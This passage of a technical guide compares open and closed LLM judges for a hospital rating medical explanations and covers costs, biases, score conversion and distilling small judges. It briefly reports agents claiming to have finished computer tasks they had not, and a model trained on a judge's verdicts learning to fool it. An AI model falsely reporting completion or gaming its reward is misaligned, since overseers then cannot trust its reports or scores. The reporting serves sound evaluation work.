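| GPT-oss 20B | Open | 762 ± 45 | 2% |

The best open judge is 246 points behind the leader, but about level with the third-best closed judge. GPT-5.5's second place is doubtful because it wrote the conversations and fell to seventh when another model wrote them. Open judges differ from each other much more than the best open judge differs from the best closed one, so the hospital can infer little about how well a model will judge just from knowing that it is open-weight.

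Gemma 4 31B is the most practical option for a small organisation. It cost $0.0023 per pair, so judging 10,000 pairs would cost $23, compared with more than $230 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma's 31 billion parameters take up 62 gigabytes, which fits on a single large graphics processor. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters would take up 2.2 terabytes.

Price per token can be a poor guide to total cost because some judges reason at much greater length than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an average of 1,723 tokens per pair and Opus 4.7 wrote 549, while several mid-ranked judges wrote 7,000 to 10,000. On the hospital's own machines, the extra tokens would take longer to generate.

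### What the weaker judges got wrong

The weaker judges tended to mistake other flaws for evasions. Evasions make up about 17% of the pairs, but the lowest-ranked judge chose evasion nearly 60% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers stayed within two percentage points of the true share for every kind of flaw.

The weaker judges did more than mislabel flaws, so their errors may matter even to a hospital that only wants to know which explanation is better. When Tang and colleagues ignored the kind of flaw and required only the right conversation and turn, the ranking of judges hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.968, although the gaps between judges narrowed.

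The judges also scored each conversation in 100 pairs on its own, from 1 to 10. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations more than 4 points higher than the flawed ones. For the three weakest judges the difference was less than 1 point, so a filter that used their scores would let many flawed conversations through.

Tang and colleagues tested whether a better prompt could make up for a weaker judge, using Opus 4.7, which came 11th. They studied its mistakes and wrote four new prompts, which added hints about the categories, an explicit comparison of the two conversations, decision rules or step-by-step reasoning. With each of them, Opus 4.7 still did worse than Sonnet 4.6 and the older Opus 4.6 did with the ordinary prompt. They conclude that a team should change judges instead of rewriting prompts.

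That conclusion is too broad for a test of one model. Their explanation is that Opus 4.7 sets its own reasoning length and often stops too soon. If so, a setting that makes it reason for longer might help where rewording did not, but they do not report trying one. The advice is still reasonable as a way to save time, because the hospital can try a second model in minutes before it spends a week on prompts.

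### Why some tests show hardly any gap

The gap between open and closed judges is much smaller on tests of preference. The table compares the best open and closed judges on RankJudge and on the three benchmarks that Norman and colleagues used. It also includes results from *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which had 27 models judge whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer.

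| Test | What the judge has to recognise | Best closed judge | Best open judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, kappa | The completion people preferred | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.511 | DeepSeek V3.2, 0.486 |
| RewardBench, kappa | The completion marked as better | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.898 | GPT-oss 120B, 0.880 |
| JudgeBench, kappa | The correct answer | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.875 | Kimi K2.5, 0.720 |
| RankJudge, rating | The planted flaw | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1959 | Kimi K2.6, 1713 |
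| OSReward, accuracy | Whether the agent finished the task | Claude Opus 4.8, 89.7% | Kimi K2.5, 85.9% |
| OSReward's hard cases, accuracy | The same, where appearances mislead | Claude Opus 4.8, 69.7% | Qwen3.5 397B, 58.5% |

The difference between open-weight and closed judges on MT-Bench is within the margin of error. Open-weight judges may already be good enough for questions of taste, where extra ability in mathematics or logic helps little. Alternatively, MT-Bench may be too insensitive to separate good judges from mediocre ones.

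Some evidence supports the second explanation. OpenAI released GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 over nearly two years, and their kappas on JudgeBench rose from 0.309 to 0.487 and then 0.606, while their kappas on MT-Bench barely changed (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). GPT-oss 120B had the third-highest kappa of all 21 judges on RewardBench but came second from last on RankJudge. A team that chose it for its RewardBench score would not have known that it was poor at finding flaws in long conversations.

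MT-Bench's labels also limit what it can show. Any judge can choose between a very good and a very poor completion, so those pairs do not separate the judges. On close pairs, people disagree with one another. Suppose a voter sides with the majority on 65% of close pairs. A judge that always picks the majority's choice will agree with that voter 65% of the time. A judge that picks it only 80% of the time will agree on

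0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59

of the pairs. A 20-point difference in accuracy has become a 6-point difference in agreement, which would be hard to detect with 200 pairs.

Some evidence also supports the first explanation. Haldar and colleagues found that the open judges they tested agreed with experts on coherence and relevance about as closely as the experts agreed with one another, but they tested no closed judges and did not cover clarity. On the long texts of LongJudgeBench, the open-weight GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 were more accurate than GPT-5.2, although failed calls probably explain part of GPT-5.2's low result.

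A good open-weight judge is probably enough for ranking chatbots over many prompts, because the differences are often visible and random errors partly cancel out. Nobody has shown that one is enough for choosing between two carefully edited versions of the same explanation. The hospital can test this by having five patients compare each of its close pairs and checking how often an open and a closed judge agree with the majority. This takes more ratings per pair, but a majority of five is a much more stable standard than a single vote.

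### When a judge is too lenient

The results on computer tasks concern correctness, but they show how open and closed judges can differ on hard cases. Sun and colleagues collected 284 runs that were difficult to judge, 70% of which had failed. In many of them, the agent said it had finished when it had not. Opus 4.8 recognised about 70% of both the failures and the successes. Qwen3.5 397B accepted 92% of the successes but caught only 44% of the failures.

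When failures and successes count equally, the judges are much closer, at 69.7% and 67.9%. Most of the 11-point gap in the table therefore comes from Qwen accepting runs more readily, in a set with many failures. That depends partly on the threshold for acceptance. With an open model, a team can raise the threshold by reading the probability behind each verdict and requiring, say, 90% confidence. Sun and colleagues did not test this, so it is uncertain how much of the gap it would close.

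Cost also limits the use of the best judges here. A single pass over all 1,019 runs cost about $100 with Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. The best judge that cost less than $3 was right on 57.0% of the hard cases.

### An open judge that agreed best with experts

An older open model sometimes does better than newer closed ones. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) had models translate sentences into a formal logic that describes what agents can achieve over time. In one example, a drone can guarantee its eventual return to base, "and the rover can too," so the correct formula has to state the guarantee separately for each.

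Six judges compared translations with a reference formula and decided whether the meaning was the same. Two experts checked 599 of the translations and reached a shared verdict on 598. The table shows how well each judge matched them:

| Judge | Type | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 81.8% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 73.7% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 72.7% | 0.44 |
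| Gemma 2 27B | Open | 59.4% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 56.9% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 50.7% | 0.16 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 were too strict. They often rejected a translation for using a different name for the same thing, such as "patient_discharged" instead of "discharged", although they were instructed to accept such changes. When both rejected a translation that Llama accepted, the experts agreed with Llama 160 times and with the GPT models 26 times.

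Aruta and colleagues conclude that the better a model is at writing translations, the worse it is at judging them. But they tested only six judges, which is too few to support a general rule, and Gemma 2, an older and weaker model, judged about as badly as GPT-5.4. Their sample also had an unusually large share of translations on which the judges disagreed, so all the agreement figures are probably lower than they would be on an ordinary sample.

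A strong model can apply a stricter standard than people do, and a published ranking will not show this. If the hospital's judge rejects every explanation that uses a common drug name instead of the official one, a few dozen patient ratings should reveal the problem. Llama 3.3 70B came second from last on JudgeBench, which also tests correctness, so even two tests of correctness can rank the same judge very differently.

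### How large the model needs to be

A larger model usually judges better than a smaller one from the same family, but the gains are uneven. Yang and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 at 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The table compares the accuracy of the smallest and largest versions with that of the study's best judge. Three of the four datasets contain pairs. In the fourth, Judge's Verdict, people gave each answer to a technical question one of three grades.

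| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

When Yang and colleagues compared each model size with the next one up, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a reliable gain, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. The 32-billion model may still be better than the 4-billion one, since accuracy on LLMBar rose from 61.7% to 67.8% between those sizes, and two steps that are each too small to confirm can add up to a real improvement. On PandaLM, however, the 32-billion model did no better than the 1.7-billion one, which is about a nineteenth of its size.

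Small models also had stronger biases. Qwen3 1.7B changed its verdict on 32% of LLMBar pairs when the completions swapped places, while the larger MiniMax models did so on 12 to 15%. Adding meaningless padding to a completion swayed Qwen3 1.7B 55% of the time and the MiniMax models about 13% of the time.

Biskupski and Kleber reached a similar conclusion about the smallest models after testing 37 models, mostly on detecting harmful content. Most models below 1.5 billion parameters failed to reliably give a verdict in a simple structured format that a program could read. In the accuracy test that followed, Qwen2.5 7B was the only model of 8 billion parameters or fewer to pass, even though small models had a lower pass mark. Gemma 2 27B and Mixtral 8x7B also failed, despite being larger.

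These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer small models may do better. The ratings on RankJudge suggest that a model's family and design matter as much as its size. The Qwen3.5 models with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters scored 1373, 1422 and 1571, yet Gemma 4 31B scored 1695. One possible reason is that Qwen3.5 397B uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, while Gemma 4 31B uses all of its parameters. A 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 that uses only 4 billion per token scored 1444. The hospital should therefore check both a model's total parameters and how many it uses for each token.

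Closed services can block sensitive texts, whatever the size of the model. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop three OpenAI models because the company's content filters blocked their test texts. In the work of Aruta and colleagues, a filter blocked a quotation from Shakespeare. A hospital that judges explanations of overdoses or self-harm should test a closed service on some of its most sensitive texts before committing to it.

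### When the judge changes

The hospital will eventually replace its judge, or the owner of a closed model will update it. A change in the average clarity score may then come from the judge rather than the explanations. Yang and colleagues point out that the new judge could be more or less lenient, have different biases, do worse on particular kinds of text, or write answers that the program reads differently.

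In Yang and colleagues' experiment with debates between judges, Qwen3 1.7B debated with GLM-5.1, and accuracy rose by nearly 32 points between the first round and the final verdict. But the program had counted every unreadable answer in the first round as a vote for completion A and had not saved the original answers, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate. A team should therefore save the judge's full answers, a record of which ones the program could not read, and the exact model version, prompt and settings.

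A newer version of a model is not always a better judge. Opus 4.6 did better on RankJudge than Opus 4.7, and Yang and colleagues found no reliable gain from one MiniMax release to the next between M2 and M2.7. A new judge may also need a new prompt, because Biskupski and Kleber found that the best kind of prompt depended heavily on the model.

Owners sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, as Norman and colleagues warn. The hospital can detect this by having the judge assess the same 200 texts every week. If the judge normally repeats 97% of its verdicts, that figure should rarely fall below 95% by chance. A drop to 90% would mean something had changed. The same check is worthwhile when another company hosts an open model, since that company may change its software or use a compressed copy.

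### Carrying old scores over

The most reliable way to keep scores comparable is to store the texts and have the new judge rescore them all. This is often affordable. Scoring 60,000 explanations would cost $138 at Gemma 4 31B's cost per pair on RankJudge, and the actual cost should be lower because single explanations are shorter than RankJudge's pairs of long conversations.

If there are too many texts, both judges can score the same random sample. The difference between their averages converts new scores to the old scale:

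score on the old scale = new score + (old judge's average on the sample − new judge's average on the sample)

Suppose the old judge gives 200 explanations an average score of 3.9 and the new judge gives the same explanations an average of 3.5. If this month's explanations average 3.7 with the new judge, that corresponds to 3.7 + 0.4 = 4.1 on the old scale. If the difference between the two judges' scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 across the 200 explanations, the margin of error on the conversion is about 0.08.

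A single correction works only if the new judge is stricter by about the same amount on good and bad explanations. Otherwise, the hospital can match scores by rank. If 30% of the sample gets at least 4.5 from the old judge and 30% gets at least 4.0 from the new one, a new score of 4.0 corresponds to an old score of 4.5. The sample should include recent explanations as well as old ones, because the two judges may score a new chatbot's style differently.

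Both methods use the old judge, so if it is a closed model, the hospital has to run the comparison before the owner withdraws it. The hospital also has to convert any cut-off score. If it accepted explanations that scored at least 4, keeping that cut-off with a stricter judge would mean rejecting explanations it used to accept.

Pairwise results are harder to convert. Suppose the old judge preferred explanation A to B in 70% of comparisons and the new judge prefers it in 85%. In a Bradley–Terry model, the gap in strength between A and B roughly doubles, from 0.85 to 1.73, although neither text has changed. Combining the two judges' results would mix two scales, so it is better to rerun the important pairs with the new judge and fit a new ranking to its results.

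Converted scores keep the old judge's mistakes. If the old judge overrated long explanations, their converted scores will also be too high. To learn whether the explanations have become clearer, the hospital needs patient ratings from both periods and has to correct each judge's average with the ratings from the period when it was used.

### Which judge to try first

| Situation | Judge to try first | What to check |
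|---|---|---|
| The texts must stay on the hospital's own machines | An open model of about 30 billion parameters, such as Gemma 4 31B | Agreement with patients on 200 texts |
| The hospital is ranking chatbots over many prompts | A low-cost open or closed judge | Whether it favours one chatbot's style |
| The texts are close in quality | An open and a closed judge side by side | Which one matches a majority of several raters |
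| The judge has to find the confusing passage | A high-ranking judge on RankJudge | Texts with flaws the hospital has planted itself |
| There are millions of texts | A small open model, with a stronger judge checking a sample | Flip rate and unreadable answers |
| Scores must stay comparable for years | A downloaded model | That the hospital has stored the texts, prompt and settings |
| Facts matter as well as clarity | A judge that does well on JudgeBench, with a source text | Errors on the hospital's own subject |

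## Training an open judge on a stronger model's rankings

The hospital may find that only a large model judges clarity well enough, and that running it on every explanation costs too much. The hospital can then use the large model to judge a sample of texts and train a small open-weight model to give the same verdicts. Researchers call this distillation, with the large model as the teacher and the small one as the student.

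### The procedure

1. Collect prompts like the questions patients ask, and set some aside for testing.
2. Have several models of different strengths answer each prompt, so that some pairs are easy to judge and others are close.
3. Have the teacher compare each pair in both orders, with a separate rubric for each criterion.
4. Drop the pairs on which its verdict flips.
5. Add a copy of each remaining pair with the completions swapped and the label reversed.
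6. Train the student to reproduce the verdicts.
7. Test the student against patients' choices, using the prompts set aside and completions from a model that contributed nothing to the training data.

In the second step, the student can learn to recognise one model's style instead of clarity if the better completion usually comes from that model. To prevent this, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, took both completions in every pair from the same model. The hospital could do this for at least part of its data.

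Dropping flipped verdicts can also leave many bad labels in the training data. Suppose the teacher cannot tell the completions apart in 20% of pairs and picks at random. It will pick the same winner in both orders half the time, so 10% of all pairs flip and are dropped, while another 10% are kept. About 11% of the remaining labels are then random. If the teacher judges each order twice and the hospital keeps only unanimous verdicts, that share falls to 3%, but the labelling costs twice as much.

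The hospital should keep close pairs in the test set, because the student will have to rank such pairs in use. Patients could also label a few hundred of the pairs on which the teacher reversed its ranking, since its rankings give the least guidance there.

### What the labels cost

Four completions per prompt make six pairs, so 10,000 prompts give 60,000 pairs. Judging each pair in both orders takes 120,000 calls to the teacher. At 1,500 input tokens per call, that is 180 million input tokens. The table uses the prices Willison lists for late 2026 and adds the cost of output for a 200-token explanation or 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call.

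| Teacher | Reading the pairs | Short explanations | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro or GPT-6.1 Sol | $360 | $240 | $1,200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $720 | $480 | $2,400 |

A judge that reasons first therefore costs more in output tokens than in input tokens. Even the most expensive combination, at about $3,100, is cheap compared with human labels. At one minute per pair, a person would need 1,000 hours to label 60,000 pairs.

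The hospital can cut the bill by asking for ranked lists. If the question and instructions take up 300 tokens and each completion 600, a prompt with all four completions has 2,700 tokens. Ranking each set twice, with the completions shown in a different order each time, takes 20,000 calls and 54 million tokens, less than a third of the original amount. Each ranking still yields six pairs, and the hospital can drop any pair on which the two rankings disagree.

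The teacher could also compare fewer pairs per prompt. Six pairs made from four completions overlap heavily, so 10,000 pairs from 10,000 prompts will probably teach the student more than 10,000 pairs from 1,700 prompts. With one pair per prompt, the teacher reads 30 million tokens, which costs $60 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

### The two training objectives

In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to write what the teacher wrote. If x is the judging prompt with its two completions and y is the teacher's judgement, training lowers

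loss = −log P(y | x)

where P is the probability the student gives to that judgement. If the teacher answered "A" and the student gives "A" a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. At a probability of 0.9 it is 0.11.

When a judgement includes an explanation, the training loss is a sum over every token in the judgement. With 200 tokens of explanation and one token of verdict, nearly all the terms come from the explanation, so the student may learn the teacher's phrasing better than its choices. The explanation can still be useful because it gives the reason one text won. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) uses this information by training a small judge on structured explanations written by a strong teacher.

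Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two judgements of the same pair, a right one y₊ and a wrong one y₋. These are two verdicts with their explanations, not the two completions under comparison. The loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(y₊ | x) / P₀(y₊ | x)) − log(P(y₋ | x) / P₀(y₋ | x)) ] )

P₀ is the student's probability before this stage of training, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from P₀. At the start P equals P₀, so the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the right judgement and halving that of the wrong one lowers the loss to 0.626.

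The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even while the right judgement becomes less likely, as long as the wrong one becomes less likely faster. Some developers counter this by adding a small amount of the supervised loss on the right judgement.

### From 100,000 judgements to 255

For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) built one of the first large datasets for training open judges on a stronger model's judgements. They collected answers to 105,000 questions from 11 open models and drew a random pair of answers for each question. GPT-4 scored both answers and generated reasons for the scores. They then trained versions of the open model Vicuna with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 of these judgements and kept 5,000 for testing.

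Three of their methods are still useful. They swapped the order of the answers in training to reduce position bias. They included reference answers in only some training examples, because a judge trained only with references did badly without them, and one trained only without references did badly with them. They also had the judge give its scores before its reasons, so a user who needs only the scores can stop the model early. On eight A100 GPUs, the smallest version judged 5,000 pairs in three minutes.

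Zhu and colleagues report more than 90% agreement between their judge and GPT-4, and point out that this exceeds the 82% agreement between different people on MT-Bench. The comparison is little evidence of the judge's quality, because the 90% measures how well the judge copies the one model it was trained to imitate, and it could copy a poor model perfectly.

The original Prometheus learned to score completions from GPT-4's feedback on thousands of criteria. Prometheus 2, released in 2024, could also choose the better of two completions. Its developers trained one copy of a Mistral model on scores and another on pairwise choices, then merged their parameters into a single judge. The merged judge was still sensitive to the form of its answer, and did poorly when it had to choose a winner without writing an explanation.

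By 2025, developers were getting better results from less data. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained RISE-Judge from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on about 40,000 examples. They had GPT-4o judge labelled pairs of completions, showing it each pair in both orders. If GPT-4o picked the labelled winner both times, they used its judgement for supervised fine-tuning.

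The DPO stage used the pairs that GPT-4o, the teacher, got wrong. The partly trained student wrote six judgements of each pair, then learned from them, using the existing labels to tell which were right. The table shows the percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

| Type of pair | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 32B, standard version | RISE-Judge 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 96.1 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Difficult chat | 76.1 | 76.1 | 83.3 |
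| Safety | 88.1 | 87.7 | 91.9 |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6 | 87.5 | 98.8 |
| Average | 86.7 | 87.0 | 92.7 |

The student model outperformed its teacher, which was possible because the final labels did not come from the teacher. A hospital that has only a teacher's verdicts cannot expect the same result. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 87.7, barely better than the standard version of Qwen2.5. DPO on the standard version reached 91.8, so most of the improvement came from DPO, which used outside labels on hard pairs.

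Half of the total gain came from mathematics and code. Some of that may be because the judge had trained on similar material, since the training data and RewardBench both draw on PRM800K, a collection of graded mathematics solutions. Yu and colleagues did check that no items overlapped. Scores on ordinary chat, the category closest to relevance and clarity, did not improve, but they had little room to rise.

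*DashArena* (Wang and Deng, August 2026) trained a judge on 255 pairs to compare interactive data dashboards, using screenshots and a record of what happened when a program operated the controls. The teacher was Claude Opus 4.6, and the student was Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads text and images. Adding a copy of each pair with the order swapped brought the total to 510 examples. Training took about 50 minutes on one graphics processor with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

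On 45 pairs from new tasks, the student gave the teacher's verdict 88.9% of the time. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 95%. Wang and Deng also had three people judge each of 100 other pairs, and 99 of these produced a majority:

| Judge | Agreement with the human majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 70.7% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 0.59 |
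| Trained student | 79.8% | 0.60 |

The student agreed with the majority of the three people on one more pair than its teacher did, and on nine more than the untrained model. The nine-pair gain is encouraging but close to the smallest difference that 99 pairs can reliably show. The student agreed with the majority on 92.3% of the pairs where all three people agreed and on 66.0% of the rest, so much of its remaining disagreement was on pairs that people also disagreed about.

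Training on only 64 pairs raised agreement to 76.8%. Agreement was the same with 128 pairs and rose to 79.8% with 255. Without the swapped copies, agreement with people hardly changed, but the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed fell from 93.9% to 83.8%.

A few hundred pairs were probably enough because the task was narrow. Every pair concerned a dashboard, and the prompt always asked the same question. If the hospital only wants to compare the clarity of medicine explanations, its task is similarly narrow. It could reasonably start with 250 pairs, test the result and buy more labels only if accuracy is still rising.

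### The errors a student inherits

Suppose the teacher matches people on 80% of pairs and the student matches the teacher on 90%. If their errors are independent, the student agrees with people on

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

of the pairs. The second product covers the pairs on which the teacher is wrong and the student departs from it, which makes the student right. A student that matches its teacher 90% of the time may therefore match people only 74% of the time.

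The errors may not be independent. The student's agreement with people drops to 70% if it disagrees with the teacher only where the teacher is right, and rises to 90% if it disagrees only where the teacher is wrong.

In the dashboard study, independent errors would have given about 72% agreement with people, but the student reached 79.8%. With samples this small, the difference could be chance. Or some of the teacher's mistakes may have been random. Random mistakes have no pattern for a student to learn, so training tends to average them out.

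An open judge trained on a stronger model's rankings learns that model's consistent mistakes. If the stronger model ranks padded explanations higher, it will do so whichever order the completions appear in, so a filter that removes verdicts that change with the order will keep those labels. Adding copies of the training examples with the order swapped doesn't help either, since the longer text is still labeled the winner.

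Yu and colleagues dealt with length by balancing their data so that the better answer was equally likely to be longer or shorter. The hospital can do the same with its teacher's verdicts. If the longer text wins 7,000 of 10,000 pairs, the hospital can keep all 3,000 pairs that the shorter text won and a random 3,000 of the rest. This discards 4,000 pairs and removes any real link between length and clarity from the data, so it is worth doing only if patients' choices show that the teacher overrates length.

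A bias that is harder to spot can arise when the chatbot under test learned from the same teacher as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favoured models trained on data those judges had generated. The bias was stronger for smaller student models and especially hard to detect on subjective questions, which include those about clarity and coherence.

The finding concerns teachers acting as judges, but a distilled judge could well pick up the same preference from its labels. If the hospital trains both its chatbot and its judge on one model's output, the chatbot will write in a style that the judge has learned to reward.

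Comparing the judge's rankings with patients' choices can reveal leakage, just as it can reveal self-preference. If the judge overrates this chatbot but agrees closely with patients on others, leakage is a likely cause. The simplest precaution is to use a teacher from a different company than the model whose output trained the chatbot. In the dashboard study, the student placed its own teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, in the middle group of the seven models it ranked. This is evidence against a strong bias toward the teacher, though a weaker one could have gone unnoticed.

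### Hard pairs and wrong labels

Close pairs seem the most valuable for training, since even an untrained judge gets the easy pairs right, but their labels are also the most often wrong. Tang and colleagues tested how difficulty affects training, using their pairs of conversations containing a planted flaw. They split the pairs into the hardest 20%, the next 20% and the remaining 60%, and trained Qwen3.5 4B on the same number of pairs from each group.

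The easier the training pairs, the better the student did on a separate set of clean pairs. Training on the easiest group produced a score more than twice as high as training on the hardest. The researchers attribute this to mislabelled pairs, which were most common in the hardest group.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of difficulty. A model with 4 billion parameters may learn little from pairs that most leading judges get wrong, even if every label is correct. Hard pairs did help in RISE-Judge, where their labels came from outside the teacher. This suggests that labels matter a great deal, although the student was also much larger.

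For the hospital, this means training mostly on pairs that the teacher judges confidently. If the hospital also wants to include close pairs, it should have several patients label them.

### When a trained judge becomes a narrow classifier

Training can make a judge unable to switch criteria when the prompt changes. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran each of four trained judges on the others' tests. The JudgeLM, PandaLM and MT-Bench columns show percentage accuracy on pairs, and the Prometheus column shows the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores.

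| Judge | What it learned to give | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Prometheus' scores | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | Scores for a pair | 82.4 | 68.2 | 0.40 | 48.7 |
| PandaLM 7B | Choices | 66.4 | 69.0 | 0.42 | 55.2 |
| Auto-J 13B | Choices and scores | 77.8 | 72.2 | 0.61 | 51.7 |
| Prometheus 13B | Single scores | 24.6 | 29.0 | 0.86 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4 | No special training | 84.2 | 75.8 | 0.74 | 66.9 |

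Prometheus beat GPT-4 on the kind of task it was trained on but failed when it had to choose between two answers. Having it score each answer separately and comparing the scores raised its accuracy on JudgeLM's pairs to 54.2%, which was still poor. The judges trained to compare answers lost less accuracy on each other's pairs, so changing the form of the task did more harm than changing the texts.

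The trained judges also did badly on the parts of LLMBar where the worse answer looks better on the surface. Their accuracy there ranged from 17% to 47%, while GPT-4's ranged from 64% to 77%.

The most important result for judging separate criteria is that Auto-J and Prometheus did not judge factual accuracy or toxicity better when asked about those qualities specifically. Huang and colleagues found that the judges' original general prompts were always slightly more accurate on the same texts, by at most about four points. They conclude that both judges had lost the ability to follow instructions. But in one of their own tests, a safety prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy on safety comparisons from 71.8% to 86.9%, which goes against that conclusion.

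To find out what such judges had learned, the researchers trained DeBERTa, an older type of model that assigns labels but cannot write explanations, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's pairs, close to JudgeLM's own 82.4%. The researchers argue that the trained judges are in effect classifiers fitted to one task. The results on Auto-J's data support this argument less well, since DeBERTa scored 31.7% there and a retrained Vicuna scored 47.6%.

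All four judges are from 2023 or early 2024, and newer models may keep more of their flexibility. Yu and colleagues trained RISE-Judge on one part ordinary conversation to four parts judging data, and it remained about as good at conversation as the standard Qwen2.5. They did not test whether RISE-Judge could apply a new criterion.

A student can ignore the criterion and still look accurate. Suppose the clearer explanation is also the more relevant one in 85% of pairs. A student that gives the same answer to both questions can be right about both in those pairs and about one of the two in the rest, for an average accuracy of

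0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925

The hospital should therefore test the student separately on pairs where one text is clearer and the other more relevant. A student that picks the same text whichever criterion it is given will be right only half the time on these pairs. Adding more of them to the training data forces the student to use the criterion.

Another solution is to train one judge per criterion. With LoRA, the hospital can keep a single base model and add a small set of parameters each for relevance, clarity and coherence. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) uses training settings chosen separately for each of six criteria. It also combines pairwise examples with single scores, which may make a judge less dependent on one form of question.

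A narrow judge can also pass its low-confidence cases to a stronger model. Huang and colleagues did this with a trained judge and GPT-4, and the combination was about as accurate as GPT-4 alone for half the fees.

### How long a trained judge stays useful

As the hospital's chatbot improves, a judge trained on its older explanations may become less able to judge new ones. Singh and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems and on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They divided nine models into a weaker group, which solved 17 to 26% of the mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42 to 50%.

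Each pair contained one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote several judgements of every pair, and the researchers used the answer key to sort these into right and wrong. They then trained three open models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and both at once. A pair counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

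All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers to new mathematics problems, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The average loss was 3.6 points, but the same three models lost an average of 3.5 points before any training, so the stronger models' pairs were harder to judge. Singh and colleagues instead read the loss as a failure to generalise to newer models.

A better test keeps the answers fixed and changes the training data. These are the results on the stronger models' answers after DPO:

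| Judge | Before training | Trained on weaker models' answers | Trained on stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.1% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.0% | 65.4% | 69.7% |

Up-to-date training data raised accuracy in all nine comparisons, by an average of 4.1 points, and lowered it on the weaker models' answers by an average of only 1.1 points. A judge trained on older data therefore loses accuracy on new models, but the two Mistral models kept most of their gain from training. On MMLU-Pro, up-to-date data helped less, adding 1.3 to 4.4 points.

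Giving an old judge a short round of extra training might save money, but for all three judges it left accuracy about 4 points lower than training from scratch on the stronger models' answers. For Ministral, the extra round brought no gain on those answers. Singh and colleagues conclude that the extra round nearly removes the advantage of training from scratch, which is inconsistent with their accuracy figures. The extra round made only one pass through the data instead of three, so a longer one might do better.

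New questions were a larger problem than new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons on mathematics, judges scored 2.1 to 10.2 points lower on questions they had not seen in training. Before training, the gap for the same judges was less than 2 points, so the loss is mostly not because the new questions were harder.

All this evidence comes from questions with a checkable answer. A judge that has seen a mathematics problem in training may remember its solution and recognise it in a new answer. A judge of clarity has no such solution to remember, so its performance could drop less on new questions. But better chatbots might produce explanations that are all fairly clear, which would make them harder to rank. The hospital can measure this by training the judge on explanations from its older chatbots and testing it on explanations from the newest.

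The texts a judge ranks change fastest when a model is training on that judge's verdicts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B trained on the verdicts of a Qwen3 8B judge and scored up to 90.8% on Arena-Hard-V2 by learning to write in a way that fooled judges. A student judge that supplies rewards in reinforcement learning needs fresh human checks throughout the training.

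### Whether the teacher's owner allows it

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict training on their models' output. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 forbids customers from using output to develop models that compete with its products, "except for a Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) spelled out such an exception, which let customers train models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data" as long as they did not distribute the models or offer them commercially to others.

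If that exception still applies in the same form, it probably covers a judge that answers "A" or "B" and stays inside the hospital. A judge that writes long explanations is harder to call a classifier. Publishing the judge's parameters would take it outside the exception. The judge would then be allowed only if it did not compete with OpenAI's products, which is uncertain because OpenAI's models also judge texts.

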